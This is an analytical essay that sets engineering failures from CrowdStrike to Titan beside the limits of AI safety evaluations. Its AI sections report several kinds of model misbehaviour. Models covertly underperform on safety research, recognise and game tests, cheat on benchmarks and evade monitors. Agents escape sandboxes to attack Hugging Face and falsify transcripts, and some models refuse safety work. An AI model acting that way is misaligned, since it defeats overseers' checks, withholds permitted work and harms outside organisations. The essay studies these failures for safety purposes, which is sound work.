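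Seventy years later, the security company CrowdStrike also relied on tests that left out one condition of real use. On 19 July 2024 it sent an update to its Falcon program, which runs deep inside Windows. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, about 8.5 million computers crashed, disrupting hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then the crashed computers could no longer start normally.

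The update contained new rules for recognising attacks. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a rule of this type could refer to 21 values, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. A rule that used the 21st value would make the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows. In every earlier test, the engineers had put a wildcard, which accepts anything, in the 21st place, so the program had never needed the missing value. An automated validator then compared each new rule with a written definition that also listed 21 values, so it passed the rule that caused the crash.

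CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for the release: a successful stress test in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the earlier release of four rules of the same type without trouble. Those four rules also had the wildcard. None of the three could have revealed the missing value, which makes them an extreme case of dependent checks rather than separate pieces of evidence.

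CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, starting with its own staff. But it sent rule updates to all customers at once, because it regarded these updates as data rather than code. Microsoft's certification tests covered each version of the program only with the rules that existed when it was certified, so they did not cover later rule updates.

After the outage, CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the program check the length of the list, and began testing every field with non-wildcard values. It also introduced staged releases, which help even when the validator is wrong. If the update had first gone to one in 1,000 of the computers that crashed, about 8,500 would have failed before anyone decided whether to continue.

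CrowdStrike's own account therefore links its trust in a check to its decision to release the rules. The account does not establish that the company would have released them in stages if it had trusted the validator less. CrowdStrike had never staged the release of such updates, perhaps because they usually have to reach customers quickly to be useful against a new attack.

### Analyses that rested on a wrong assumption

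The Sleipner A platform was to stand on the North Sea floor on a base of 24 hollow concrete cells. Where three cells met, they left a small triangular space, called a tricell, that was open to the sea. On 23 August 1991, in a Norwegian fjord, the builders were letting water into the base to lower it so that they could later float the deck over it. At a depth of about 65 metres, the wall of a tricell broke and the base sank, but nobody died.

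The designers had checked the base with a finite-element analysis, in which a computer divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces on each. They used 23,000 pieces, but these represented the tricells badly. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss*, the calculated shear forces (those that tend to make one part of a wall slide past the next) were only 53% of the correct values where the structure failed.

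Because the calculated shear was so low, the designers put no stirrups, the steel loops that resist it, in the part of the wall that failed. They also made some steel bars too short. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Failure of an Offshore Platform* reports that bars half a metre longer would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more water. Statoil, the platform's owner, concluded that these errors had combined with a third, the failure to design the joint between the cells separately. The builder's inquiry agreed on the main cause, and Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that trials on eight full-scale sections confirmed it.

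A wall designed for 53% of the real force survives only if it is about 1.9 times as strong as its design requires. The error was too large for the safety margin, as in the example of the beam that lost half its strength. A second engineer who ran the same computer model would have got the same wrong forces.

A hand calculation would have been a much better second check. If water presses evenly on a wall held at both ends, each end must carry half the total force. Suppose the wall is four metres wide, with 65 metres of water on one side and air on the other. The pressure is about 650 kilonewtons per square metre, so each end must carry about 1,300 kilonewtons for every metre of the wall's height, and a computer result of 690 would be obviously wrong. NAFEMS's *NBC Number 06* (2016), a teaching exercise based on the accident, points out that engineers can often predict from experience where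 the critical places in such a structure will be.

These findings explain the loss even if the analysis made no one careless. Sleipner is good evidence that a detailed calculation can miss a catastrophic error, but not that people behaved differently because the design had passed the check.

An assumption in the Boeing 737 MAX's safety assessment affected how much protection the designers built in. The aircraft had an automatic system, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. Boeing had to assess what would happen if MCAS did this by mistake. According to Shepardson (2019), it assumed that the pilots would take "immediate and appropriate" action to correct it.

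Boeing assumed that crews would respond to an MCAS failure in time to save the aircraft. It therefore classed the failure in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic, and let MCAS rely on one sensor at a time. If Boeing had expected some crews to respond too late and lose the aircraft, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out this design.

Boeing had tested pilots in a simulator, but it simulated only the unwanted movement of the tail surface and not the sensor failure behind it, so the test pilots faced only one problem. In the two accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about speed and altitude, while MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A Lion Air aircraft crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

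The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) that the crews had not responded as Boeing had assumed. It also criticised the FAA, whose guidance let manufacturers make such assumptions without properly considering how many alarms might sound at once. It left the question of whether the crews had made mistakes to the Indonesian and Ethiopian inquiries.

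After the first crash, the FAA and Boeing reminded crews how to stop unwanted movement of the tail surface, and the aircraft stayed in service. They were again relying on crews to respond promptly and correctly. Boeing later changed the software to compare two sensors. According to an FAA official quoted by Shepardson, MCAS could not operate if the sensors' readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and it could normally operate only once. These changes make the aircraft's safety depend less on what a crew does in the first few seconds.

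### Past survival taken as proof of safety

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber rings should have sealed a joint in one of the solid-fuel boosters, but hot gas escaped through it. NASA knew that gas had damaged such rings on earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, but every shuttle had come back, and flights continued.

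The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the commission that investigated the accident. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts his view that NASA officials had fooled themselves by treating the damaged rings as a sign of how much the joint could take. He compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little reason to expect to survive the next. Feynman (1986), in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, added that NASA's criteria for approving a flight had often gradually loosened.

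In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. Engineers find something that the design does not allow for, examine it and judge it acceptable. They come to expect it, and they judge the next, slightly worse case against it. Each step can be small and well documented. Vaughan argued that NASA's managers followed their own rules and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

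Feynman was harsher, saying that NASA had either misled Congress and the public on purpose or lacked common sense, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*. If Vaughan is right, even honest managers can make such a decision, because they no longer see anything unusual. To prevent it, someone would have to compare the latest flight with the original requirement instead of with the previous flight.

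Feynman also found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

The flight record could not settle this disagreement. Twenty-four shuttle flights had succeeded before Challenger's last. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 79% if the true risk was one in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, and almost 100% if it was one in 100,000, as the managers claimed. The record was therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' figure as under the engineers', too small a difference to justify preferring either. By the end of the programme NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

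The day before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching because cold weather might stiffen the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's own managers then withdrew the advice. The managers expected the engineers to prove that the launch was unsafe, which reversed the usual burden of proof. They did so because shuttles had survived earlier flights with imperfect seals, which made flying that way look normal.

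The people responsible for Nimrod XV230 held a similar belief about a much older aircraft. The Royal Air Force patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry (the Nimrod Review, published in 2009), wrote in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017) that the physical cause was leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe.

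BAE Systems prepared the Nimrod fleet's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The work took nearly four years, ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the passages of the Review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It contained many errors and missed the most important dangers. He found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

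Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how this assumption shaped the work. The task was to show from old design documents that the aircraft was safe, and nobody set out to look for ways it might not be. People who search only for evidence of safety will find some in almost any aircraft that has flown for 30 years, so the result depended little on whether the Nimrod was dangerous. By Bayes' rule, a pass was therefore almost no evidence that it was safe.

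The 30 years were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If there is no other evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about a 3% chance that a particular kind of accident will happen in the next year after 30 years without one. The formula assumes that the aircraft and the way it is used stay the same. But engineers had added equipment for refuelling the Nimrod in the air, and this was one of the two fire risks that the safety case should have identified. The aircraft were also ageing, and the RAF was using them heavily in Iraq and Afghanistan.

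Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces Haddon-Cave's conclusion that a careful safety case would have led to the discovery and removal of the fire risks, and so would have prevented the accident. This finding concerns a missed opportunity, which is different from harm caused by false confidence. People who already thought the Nimrod safe would probably have kept flying it without a safety case. The actual safety case may still have made things worse by giving any doubters a reason to stop asking questions, but this is harder to demonstrate than its errors.

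### A monitor that did not change the decision

Titan, a submersible that carried people to the wreck of the Titanic, had an unusual carbon-fibre hull. Its operator, OceanGate, did not have the vessel certified by an independent classification society. Instead, it promoted a monitoring system with sensors that detected the sound of breaking fibres and measured how the hull deformed. The company claimed the system would warn the pilot early enough to return to the surface. In June 2023 the hull imploded, killing all five people on board.

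David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, had objected to this plan in 2018 because he feared that the sensors might give only milliseconds of warning before an implosion. The sensors gave almost a year's warning. After a dive in July 2022 the people on board heard a loud bang, and on later dives the hull deformed differently. In its August 2025 report, the U.S. Coast Guard found that OceanGate should have analysed the monitoring data and acted on them during the 2022 expedition. According to Professional Mariner's *Titan report calls for stronger oversight of submersibles*, the company took no action. Two months later, the NTSB concluded in its own report that OceanGate had analysed the data wrongly and so had not realised that the hull was damaged.

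Lochridge was therefore wrong about the sensors, at least on this occasion, but right to doubt the plan as a whole. A monitor protects people only if damage produces a signal in time, someone recognises it, and the operator then stops. If the sensors detect 90% of dangerous damage but the operator stops in only half of those cases, the monitor prevents 45% of the accidents, and better sensors could raise that to 50% at most.

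The Coast Guard named inadequate design, certification, maintenance and inspection as the main causes of the Titan submersible's implosion. It also criticised the lack of rules for such vessels and what it called a toxic workplace culture. Deliso (2025), in *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight*, reports that OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, had received repeated warnings about the submersible.

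Titan looks like the clearest case of risk compensation among the seven, since OceanGate cited the monitor when it took people to great depths in an uncertified hull. But Rush disliked outside certification anyway and might have gone ahead without a monitor. He was on board when the hull imploded, so he presumably believed what he told his passengers. The monitor may have been a reason for his confidence or only a way of explaining it to others.

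### What accident cases cannot show

All seven cases are known because something failed. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 projects rely heavily on one passed check and 100 do not, and that 1% of each group fail. Investigators would study ten accidents and find heavy reliance in nine. A reader of their reports might conclude that such reliance is dangerous, even though the failure rate is the same without it. To find out whether reliance affects the failure rate, someone would also have to examine the 990 projects that succeeded.

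The engineers and managers who discussed Challenger's launch made the mistake of looking only at flights with damaged seals to judge whether cold weather harmed the seals. Damage had occurred in both warm and cool weather, so they saw no clear pattern. When the commission later included the flights without damage, the pattern became obvious. Seals had been damaged on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or above, and on all four flights at 63°F or below.

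Relying on one imperfect check has often done no harm. Engineers have used finite-element analysis for many structures that are still standing. Stopping every project that relied on such a check would also stop many that would have done no harm.

Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The committee that met after the Elba crash listed wing fatigue and a sudden loss of cabin pressure among six groups of possible causes. A modern reader can combine these two and infer fatigue in the cabin, but the committee had no evidence of that and a test of 18,000 cycles against it, while cracks had just appeared in the wing of a prototype. It thought fire was the most likely cause. Even after the tank test, the regulator's chief technical officer was not entirely convinced that fatigue had destroyed the aircraft, though he could suggest no other cause.

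Investigators start from the accident and work back to the warning that mattered, but they seldom count the equally strong warnings that were not followed by an accident. Without that count, nobody can tell how often a careful manager would have stopped work unnecessarily, or whether ignoring this warning was reckless or merely unlucky. The Comet court partly avoided the problem by judging de Havilland against what engineers knew at the time. Haddon-Cave's criticism of the Nimrod safety case also holds up fairly well, because anyone who read the safety case carefully in 2005 could have found many of its errors.

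It is even harder to show that passing a check changed what people did. The strongest evidence comes from the Comet, because the designers said the fatigue test had removed their doubts about the cabin, and the committee recommended no measures against cabin fatigue before flights resumed. CrowdStrike's statement about its validator is the next strongest, although it is the company's account of its own failure. In the other five cases, money, schedules, habit or an older belief in the system's safety could have led to the same decision.

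Investigators also can't test most of their recommendations. There is a convincing argument that CrowdStrike's staged releases should limit the damage from the next faulty update. But if they stop one after the first few thousand computers, there will probably be no public inquiry, and the incident will not be added to the seven cases.

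## Measurements of AI safety evaluations

Two Comets crashed before De Havilland learned what its fatigue test had missed. AI developers can discover some weaknesses of their evaluations without an accident by repeating an evaluation with better tools, comparing its results with the model's behavior in real use, or running it on a model in which colleagues have planted a fault.

### What the evaluations measure

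A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how many security holes it can exploit in a set of programs. A tendency evaluation measures what the model does when it has a chance to misbehave. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a post from December 2026, describes several tendency evaluations for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They test whether agents get around explicit prohibitions, hide obstacles from the user, exceed their permissions or obey unauthorised requests from other agents. Safeguard evaluations measure the protections around a model, for example how often attackers can persuade the model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

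If a model can't write attack code, whether it would refuse hardly matters. Once it can, safety depends on its tendencies and safeguards, and tendencies are hard to measure because they vary with the situation.

The easiest test of a tendency is a questionnaire, in which testers describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. The answers are weak evidence of how the model would act as an agent. The questionnaire gives a short description with the ethical problem already identified, while an agent has to notice the problem among long files and error messages, then act over many steps. Developers also train models on how to discuss ethics, so a good answer may show only that the model can produce the approved response.

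A model's behaviour can also differ from what it writes. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's account of one case. Researchers noticed that when Astra, an OpenAI model, worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, and it met about 10% of the hidden scoring criteria when the task looked like safety research and about 16% when it looked like capabilities work. In most of the original sessions, its written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, sees no evidence of a strategy and suspects that the model finds such tasks dubious but doesn't want to refuse openly. A questionnaire asking the model whether it does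 its best on safety research would probably have missed the problem.

### Why a low score is weak evidence

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, by Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example of how far a model's abilities can exceed the lower bound that an evaluation sets. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the security flaws of a common type. When another team gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Anyone who planned precautions using the first score would have underestimated the model's success rate fourteenfold.

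Further training can have the same effect, and so can examples in the prompt, which may supply a step the model was missing. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's full capabilities.

A low score is some evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If testers think there is a 50% chance that the model has the capability, and their methods would reveal it only 30% of the time, failing to find it should lower their estimate to 41%. The estimate would fall further if their methods were better, but testers rarely know how good their methods are.

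To assess the danger of people misusing a model, testers only need to find what attackers could find, not everything the model could ever do. Developers can give testers advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle, but they think current evaluations fall short. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because attackers can then do everything the testers did.

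A model that acts on its own might use abilities that no tester brought out. Developers can try to reveal hidden abilities by training the model on correct answers, but only when people know those answers. They therefore can't do this for a kind of attack that nobody has invented.

Developers also use evaluations to judge whether they can safely keep building larger models. They look for weaker "precursor" abilities and assume that these will appear well before the dangerous ones. Aircraft engineers similarly schedule inspections to find cracks before they become dangerous, but they can calculate crack growth from measured properties of the metal. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how soon a dangerous ability will follow its precursor, and a new training method might produce both together.

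Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They write that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies took precautions when tests were inconclusive, whereas the managers who launched Challenger had wanted proof that launching was dangerous.

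### Faulty benchmarks and cheating

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard scoring method, which can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real programming problems, each with tests that decide whether a model's solution works. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having software developers remove faulty problems from an older set. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected correct solutions.

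About 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, are faulty, so a model that solved everything correctly could still score as low as 84%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. Nobody can tell from a score how far these two effects cancel out. The developers who screened the set in 2024 missed many faults, which OpenAI found only by looking closely at the problems that models kept failing.

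Models can also exploit a benchmark's loopholes. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left too little data for a useful estimate. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

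The test therefore failed to measure the model's capability, but it did reveal a tendency to cheat. Instances of cheating are also hard to count. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own tests. AISI estimated how many cases the monitor misses by running it on examples of cheating that people had already found, but it still describes its counts as lower bounds.

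### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure it by counting how often the model mentions the possibility in its answers or written reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when Anthropic and outside testers examined the model in 2025, it identified the test or refused to continue about 13% of the time. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found higher rates for the same model. In November 2026, the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a comparison of six models in tests and in real use, and Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports their figures.

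| Models | Setting | How often they mentioned a test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic's and outside testers' evaluations | About 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AISI's sabotage tests | 26.5%, or 36.3% with written reasoning |
| Claude Opus 4.5, before release | AISI's sabotage tests | 12.7%, or 17.1% with written reasoning |
| Six OpenAI models | A safety test | 57.0% to 83.7% |
| The same six models | Real programming sessions | 4.6% to 23.5% |

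The two results for Sonnet 4.5 show that the rate depends on the test and the counting method as well as the model. The last row shows false alarms, in which a model working for a real user suspected it was being tested.

Several experiments suggest that these suspicions change how models behave. When Anthropic's researchers weakened the patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent fake or suspicious situations, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so its awareness of being tested explained only part of its good results.

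The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research. The researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. In tests, the model o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. But the training also made the models' remarks about being tested more explicit. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed these remarks from the written reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

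A safety evaluation can greatly underestimate how often a model misbehaves if the model behaves better when it classifies its situation as a likely test. Suppose a model never misbehaves in those situations but does so in 5% of all others. If it classifies 80% of the test runs as likely tests, the testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%.

Hsu and Arnesen found an error in the opposite direction. They tested whether agents respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised usage records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This seems to be because the models often misidentified the purpose of the test. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they inferred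 that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, perhaps because they treated the genuine warnings as an attack.

Developers therefore can't assume that a model will behave worse in use than in tests. OpenAI points out that models with better scores on this test also tended to do better in real use, so the test still helped to compare them. It seems useful for comparing models whose scores differ widely. But the gap between test and use varied by 27 points across models, which could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores. Hsu and Arnesen also caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

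Training models to be more capable may also make them reason more about how someone will grade or oversee their work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this reasoning metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. OpenAI, which published its own version of the post, reports that metagaming increased during training that focused on capabilities, in games and capability tests as well as in tests of behaviour.

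Counting how often models mention being tested may also become less useful. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. If a later model mentions tests less often, it may suspect less often that it is being tested, or it may just not write its suspicions down.

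According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic says in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. A model that recognises a test of dangerous capabilities could "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. Anthropic plans to make its tests more realistic but also to keep arguments for safety that don't depend on them, such as those based on monitoring models in use. Its February report, *Risk Report* (2026), already listed experience with earlier models and the incentives in training as grounds for its expectations about sabotage, before discussing test results. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes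 settings from "very low" to "low".

### How the UK AI Security Institute measured realism

Souly and colleagues at AISI tested whether four models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. The researchers used Petri, an open-source program in which a second AI model plays the user and makes up the responses of the software tools. The basic version of Petri often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake responses, so the researchers rebuilt the simulation to resemble Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

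To measure the improvement in realism, researchers took records of AISI staff using the real Claude Code, had an AI model summarise each task, and ran the same tasks through the simulation. They then showed models a real record next to a simulated one and asked which came from an evaluation. The best model was right 62% of the time, while most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. In another comparison, using records of sabotage tests, Sonnet 4.5 picked the original Petri as more test-like than the new version 74% of the time.

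AISI found that models could distinguish its sabotage tests from its staff's ordinary work. The models often pointed out that the tests involved unusually sensitive, high-stakes situations, which improving the simulated software cannot hide. Souly and colleagues argue that a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use, in which case the test would still represent real behaviour. This is possible, but Hsu and Arnesen's models mentioned tests far less often in real sessions than in a roughly matching test.

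AISI found no sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but people who read a sample of them judged every one to be a false alarm. However, the two newest Claude models often refused to help with safety research they considered inappropriate, such as work to reduce a model's autonomy.

The clean result is stronger evidence for some models than for others. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but AISI could not read its full reasoning and so was less likely to notice any suspicion. If a model becomes suspicious, Petri can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach. In the resulting conversation, the model may believe the scenario or may only have stopped voicing its doubts. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident that nobody will catch it.

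### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers have also planted faults in AI models, much as Campbell and colleagues put cracks in their bridge. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. Three successes in four are compatible with a true detection rate between about 20% and 99%, so the exercise shows that such audits can work but not how often they will.

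Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI agent, which found the hidden objective in 13% of its investigations. The rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many investigations. Repeating a weak check helped considerably, but the combined audit still missed the objective more than half the time.

In December 2025, UK AISI published the results of a similar exercise with ten methods for detecting sandbagging. The auditors could not reliably distinguish models that were deliberately underperforming from those that were not. A low score on a capability test could therefore result from inability, poor prompting or sandbagging, and auditors do not yet have a dependable way to rule out sandbagging.

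A fault that arises by itself during training may be easier to find than a planted one, because nobody tried to hide it, or harder, because the auditors do not know what to look for. The teams also knew they were taking part in an exercise. If auditors resemble radiologists, they will miss a larger share of faults when nearly every model they examine is sound.

Audits of models without planted faults are harder to interpret. Anthropic warns that an audit may provoke a failure more often in one model than in another because the auditors never found the version of the scenario that would have provoked it in the second. Anthropic chose its main examples from runs in which the model did not mention being evaluated, but acknowledges that this is far from enough to show that the model did not suspect an evaluation.

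### How AI models differ from bridges and aircraft

Testing can alter an engineering specimen, although metal cannot infer the purpose of a test and adjust to it. De Havilland's fatigue test of the Comet, for example, used a cabin section that the company's earlier pressure tests had strengthened.

The closest parallel in engineering is Volkswagen's emissions software. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers had exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, much as Hsu and Arnesen compared tests with real use. Volkswagen's engineers had written the program deliberately, and investigators who had the code could see what triggered it. Nobody writes such a rule into an AI model, so investigators can't find it by reading the code.

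AI models also change much faster than bridges or aircraft. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 between the summer and December of 2026. A set of cracked steel specimens remains useful for years, but OpenAI expects that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easily recognised as a test by the next. The detection probability of an unchanged evaluation may therefore fall as models become more dangerous.

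A popular AI model quickly builds up a record of use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If each had one conversation a week, they would have a billion conversations in about ten days, whereas the world's airliners take about 13 years to fly a billion hours. But unlike a plane crash, a fabricated research result or a subtle flaw in a program may go undetected. Ordinary conversations also provide little evidence about rare situations in which a model could do great harm. Developers also soon replace the model, so its record stays short.

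### What imperfect evaluations still contribute

An evaluation provides much stronger evidence when it finds a problem than when it finds none. If a model exploits 71% of the security flaws in a test, the result shows that it can exploit security flaws, whatever else the test overlooked. OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for misbehaviour in its models. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can turn such findings into fixed tests for later models, even though nobody knows what share of the problems the agents find.

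Developers can also use what an evaluation misses to improve it. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model built to work alone for very long periods, which had behaved in unwanted ways that the existing evaluations did not capture. Employees noticed the behavior because the company, in addition to running evaluations, had limited the model's use and was monitoring it. OpenAI paused access, wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access.

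Evaluations based on real work can measure fairly rare behaviour if the sample is large enough. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol take over coding tasks from its employees' records. According to Transformer, the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400. At that rate, a test with 100 such tasks would have a 78% chance of finding no cases. Testers would need about 1,200 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A company with many users can easily collect that many, but it is difficult for an outside tester who writes each scenario by hand.

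AI models can also be useful checkers, even when they miss many faults. Suppose a programmer finds 80 of 100 faults in a piece of code and an AI reviewer then finds half of the remaining 20. Together they find 90, so the unreliable reviewer has halved the number of faults that get through. If the reviewer tends to miss the same faults as the programmer and finds only four of the 20, the total is still 84. The reviewer's false alarms take time to examine, but they don't reduce the number of faults found.

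This gain depends on the programmer staying careful. It disappears if the programmer relaxes and finds only 60 faults instead of 80 with the better reviewer, or 75 with the worse one. In Skitka's experiment, such relaxation removed a little over half of the aid's benefit. An AI reviewer with the same effect would still leave the code safer than no reviewer, but a company that counted on the full benefit and cut back its human review would end up with less safe code than it expected.

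## AI incidents and decisions

In a cybersecurity evaluation, a developer asks a model to break into computers to measure what it can do, often using a version without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The isolation of the test environment is then almost the only protection for anyone outside it. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that models under test had reached real organisations' systems from environments the developers believed were isolated.

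### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI runs such tests in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). The company had "tested and validated" the sandbox it used in July 2026, according to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents escaped by combining several previously unknown flaws in an internal service that the sandbox could reach. The validation had missed these flaws, just as a crack trial provides no information about kinds of crack that its designers left out.

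In May, agents in training runs had begun leaving each other messages through this service, and some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed both late that month, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or what it meant. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed login details and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed the evaluations. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. The Comets had likewise returned to service after modifications that did not fix the fatal fault.

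OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, which they expected to examine how they had found each answer. OpenAI's version did not examine this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

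Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another safety research organisation. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and the earlier incidents in training were outside its scope. The account of what happened to the warnings in May therefore depends on OpenAI's own statements. The transcripts were also imperfect evidence, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those the investigators evaluated.

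### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. The tests used an environment run by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

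OpenAI had checked its boundary, but the check missed the flaws. Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had carefully checked that the boundary existed. Trying to reach the internet from the test machines would have taken little effort and would very probably have exposed the mistake, since the connection was open.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was inside a real company's systems, but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its attack might be real and unacceptable, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and its malicious software ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Models did harm when they mistook real systems for part of a test, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

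About one run in 23,500 led to a breach. Someone reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one, so occasional spot checks would probably have found nothing. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions either.

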